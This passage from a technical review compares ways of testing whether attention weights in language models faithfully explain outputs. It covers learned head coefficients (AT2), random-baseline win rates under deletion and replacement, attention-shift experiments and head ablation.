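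Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires a rule that converts attention weights into predicted changes, and AT2 provides one. Because its coefficients may be negative, it can predict that removing a source would make the answer more likely. However, correlation ignores scale, so AT2 learns which removals matter more than others but not how far the probability will fall. It therefore could not pass a test that requires predicting the correct size of each change.

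### Learned coefficients against the average

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the k sources with the highest scores:

drop = ln p(Y | X) − ln p(Y | X without the top k sources)

They used k = 5. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its natural log drops by 2.3. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the sources, not only the top five. It is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random ablations.

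Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and answers based on supplied documents. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to see which parts of that reasoning influenced the final response. They used 400 test examples from each dataset. The table gives the order of the methods in their charts.

| Method | Extra computation for a new answer | Performance |
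|---|---|---|
| Attention averaged over heads | Little or none | Consistently below AT2, and poor on Phi-3.5-mini |
| Size of the gradient | At least one backward pass | Consistently below AT2 |
| 32 to 256 direct ablations of the same input | 32 to 256 runs of the model | Comparable to AT2 with a substantial number of ablations |
| AT2 | Less than half the time of one run | Comparable to direct ablation |

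The comparison with the average is the most informative because both methods use the same attention weights. For Phi-3.5-mini, those weights contained a good deal of information about which sources influenced the answer, but averaging them into a heatmap hid it. Fernandes and colleagues had found a similar advantage for a learned mix of heads, although they chose the mix to help a student model rather than to predict the effects of ablation.

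Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that they reflect differences between heads that persist across tasks. But researchers can't simply pick certain layers in advance, because the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly through the other two models.

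Other methods select a subset of heads instead of averaging all of them or giving each its own coefficient. *Citation Failure* (2025) describes one that selects heads suited to retrieving information. *RCStat* (2025) gives an example of why selection can help. The best head focused on the tokens of the correct number, while the average over the layer's heads also highlighted several unrelated tokens.

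Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on the effects of ablation, so its success, like that of probes in general, shows only that the attention weights contain information about those effects. They did not compare AT2 with a learned score that ignores attention, such as one based on the words that a source and the answer share, so their results do not show how much the attention weights add. In the football example, a search for "27", "21" and "25" would have found the same tokens.

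Cohen-Wang and colleagues identify two further limits. AT2 adds up separate scores, so it can't represent interactions between sources, such as when two sentences give the same fact. Attention also reflects all the words the model could plausibly write next. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model will probably attend to evidence for both, although it writes only one.

The poor results for gradients also depend on the choice to use the gradient of the answer's log-probability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared rankings of input tokens for the same output token, using either its log-probability or its logit, the raw score before the softmax. The rank correlation was only 0.57. A different choice might have narrowed or widened the gap with AT2.

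Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to remove less important passages before the model answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each question requires two passages that are mixed with irrelevant ones. Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with 32 direct ablations. This improvement is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the ablation scores, because a method could select the relevant passages even if the model had not relied on them in its first answer.

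### Comparing the top words with random words

A large effect from altering some of the input words can be misleading if altering random words has the same effect. The preprint *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compared the effect of altering the words with the most attention with the effect of altering the same number of random words. It tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged attention over all layers and heads.

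Their test reverses the usual ablation. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attention weights and delete or replace the rest, then calculate how much of the original prediction survives:

retention = (score with kept words − score with empty input) / (score with full text − score with empty input)

In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%.

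Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that retain less of the prediction than the attention-based set does. If the attention-based set beats 46 of the 50, the win rate is 92%. A method that picked tokens at random would average about 50%. They call a method faithful above 60% and "anti-faithful" below 50%.

The table shows attention's average win rates on up to 500 texts per dataset. The first number in each cell is for deletion, and the second is for replacement with words from other texts. e-SNLI is a version of the SNLI inference dataset in which people marked the words that justify each answer.

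| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
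| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention did better than chance under both methods in 21 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, but its win rate exceeded 60% under both in only 11, none of them on SST-2. Qwen's win rate on e-SNLI was about 77% under both methods. For Llama 3.2 on the same dataset, the win rate for the same words was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6%, worse than random, with replacement.

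Some of the scores come from models that could hardly do the task. In a separate test of different prompts, GPT-2 was right on 31% to 34% of e-SNLI examples, about the same as guessing among three answers. The wording of the prompt also affected GPT-2's attention win rate under deletion on SST-2, which ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts.

With deletion, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations. Gradients scored below 50% in 14 of them and attention in four. Basu and Chakraborty found that gradients often favoured function words near the start of a sentence, such as "a" in a review that called a film gorgeous. But gradients had the higher win rate for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, at 97.2% compared with 85.2% for attention. Their win rate was also much more stable than attention's for Llama 3.2 on that dataset, at 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with replacement.

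In Serrano and Smith's erasure tests on recurrent classifiers, gradients usually gave a better ranking than attention, but they were taken with respect to the attention weights rather than the input tokens. Attention also doesn't do better than gradients in every Transformer. For BERT on IMDb, Basu and Chakraborty found that gradients did significantly better than random words on 57.4% of reviews, while attention did so on 33.2%.

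They also checked whether the words that people find convincing are the ones that preserve the model's prediction. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI, they measured the overlap between each method's top words and the words people had marked. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was at most 0.033 in either direction. With about 400 examples per model, they could reliably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a weaker link remains possible. For these models, a heatmap's agreement with human judgement is almost no help in predicting whether its words preserved the prediction.

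### Why deletion and replacement disagree

Deletion turns "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" into "gorgeous seductive". The broken grammar or the short length may affect the model's output, as well as the missing words. Replacement turns the phrase into something like "gorgeous a seductive an", which keeps the length but adds words that may affect the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty excluded replacement words that indicate a class, but their filter missed some.

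An inference task is especially vulnerable to added words. If the kept words are "dog" and "sleeping" and the replacements include "man" and "running", the model might detect a contradiction that the original sentences did not contain. Deletion can't introduce a contradiction in this way, but it can remove the words that show which sentence each remaining word belongs to. Either problem could affect the attention-based set more or less than the random sets. Basu and Chakraborty did not establish which of these problems caused the large gap for Llama 3.2.

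The length of the text also matters. On IMDb, replacement gave attention a higher win rate than deletion in four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty think this is because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. They also tried a third method, replacing words in SST-2 sentences with a marker for unknown words. GPT-2's attention win rate was then 12.9%, compared with 59.8% for deletion in the same experiment. They left this method out of their main tests because it made the outputs of models like GPT-2 degenerate.

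Basu and Chakraborty conclude that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the intervention used to test it. A more cautious reading is that each intervention measures something different. Deletion tests whether the kept words are enough on their own, and replacement tests whether they are enough among unrelated words. Neither meets Madsen and colleagues' condition that training should have prepared the model for the intervention. Basu and Chakraborty advise using at least two interventions and treating a large gap between their scores as uncertainty about the result, which is good advice under either reading.

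Basu and Chakraborty tested only average attention, so their results don't contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues' success with AT2. Both teams found that average attention works well in some cases and badly in others. The 42.6% for Llama 3.2 is evidence against the usual heatmap, but a learned combination of the same model's heads might do better. That combination would need its own test with deletion and replacement.

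### Shifting attention without changing the text

Experimenters can also change the attention weights while leaving the text unchanged. In their July 2026 preprint *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya changed the attention given to function words, among which they counted articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They had observed that average attention to a word falls steeply with distance, and wanted to know whether function words help carry information across a sentence. If function words do this by receiving attention, giving them more should improve the model's use of earlier text.

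Dangal and Shakya added a constant δ to the attention score of every function word, in all layers and heads, before the softmax:

α′_j = exp(s_j + δ_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k + δ_k)

Here δ_j equals δ for function words and 0 for other words. They tried values of δ up to 2. To confirm that the weights had changed, they measured attention to function words five tokens back. It rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, a relative increase of 16%, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a relative increase of 24%.

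The output mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, with a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.0 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that function words contribute through the information in their hidden states.

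Several limitations make this weak evidence. Dangal and Shakya do not clearly define the outcome behind these percentages. They checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They also applied the same change to every head, so benefits in some heads could have cancelled out harm in others. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems have.

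The shift is also puzzlingly small. With δ = 2, the exponential for each function word becomes about 7.4 times as large before the softmax rescales the weights. In a single head, the weights on function words would rise by as little as 16% to 24% only if those words already had roughly 80% of the attention. The starting values are very close to the averages for words of all kinds at that distance in Dangal and Shakya's first experiment, which were 0.0113 for OPT and 0.0110 for LLaMA. The check may therefore have included other words, in which case the real shift towards function words was larger than reported.

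Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models that lose attention faster with distance are worse at recalling facts. They gave each model four invented facts about people with rare names and measured how often it ranked the right name above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. Attention had fallen more in LLaMA (90%) than in OPT (82%), so the result is what the loss of attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya wrote that it was the opposite.

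Other results from the same experiment support their view better. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, recall rose from 36.0% to 84.0% in OPT and from 35.5% to 58.5% in LLaMA, while average attention fell sharply in both. But the spacing between the facts also changed, so distance may not have been the only cause.

### Removing attention heads

Shifting attention in every head at once can't show which heads matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that remove heads individually. The simplest method, zero ablation, sets a head's output to zero and measures how much worse the model performs. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average, which is less likely to give later layers an unusual input. Learned pruning selects which heads to keep during training, using an adjustable switch for each head and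 a penalty for keeping too many.

Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues (2019) removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important. One explanation, from Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis of vector lengths, is that a head can put a large weight on a separator and still add very little to the output.

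A head's function can be important even if removing that head has little effect. Suppose two heads both carry information from "not" to "good". Removing either one may leave a sentiment classifier's predictions unchanged, while removing both makes it misclassify "not good". Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance then depends on which other heads are present, so testing heads one at a time can miss it.

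They recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. That is sound advice, but they overstate the older evidence against attention. They write that removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused "catastrophic failures" in Serrano and Smith's experiments. Those experiments removed hidden states rather than tokens, and ranking them by attention usually worked better than ordering them randomly.

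### Predicting a change and causing one

AT2 uses the original attention weights to predict how removing part of the text will change a model's output. Dangal and Shakya kept the text the same and tested the effect of changing the weights. A model can give a positive result on the first test and a negative one on the second.

Suppose one head copies the number 21 from a football report into the answer. A second head also puts a large weight on 21, but the value vector it multiplies by that weight is so short that the head has almost no effect. The second head's weights rise and fall with the first's, so they would also predict that removing 21 changes the answer, and AT2 could give both heads large coefficients. But changing only the second head's weights would not change the output.

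Conversely, a model may depend on a head whose weights are little help in finding the passage behind a particular answer. For example, a head that always gives most of its attention to the previous word has nearly the same pattern for every text, but the model may use it to process word order, and disrupting it could damage every answer.

The two kinds of intervention also differ in strength. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cut off all attention to a source, which prevents its information from reaching the answer. Dangal and Shakya only gave function words more attention. If a model already gets what it needs from those words, extra attention may not help, even though removing them would make the output worse. Attention weights could therefore still be good predictors of which passages matter, even though the extra attention did not improve the output.

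This distinction affects systems that save memory by discarding tokens that have received little attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that such systems may lose tokens whose hidden states the model still needs. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it increased the attention to a token instead of discarding the token. A direct test would discard either the tokens with the lowest weights or an equal number at random, and compare how much each choice lowers the probability of the original output.
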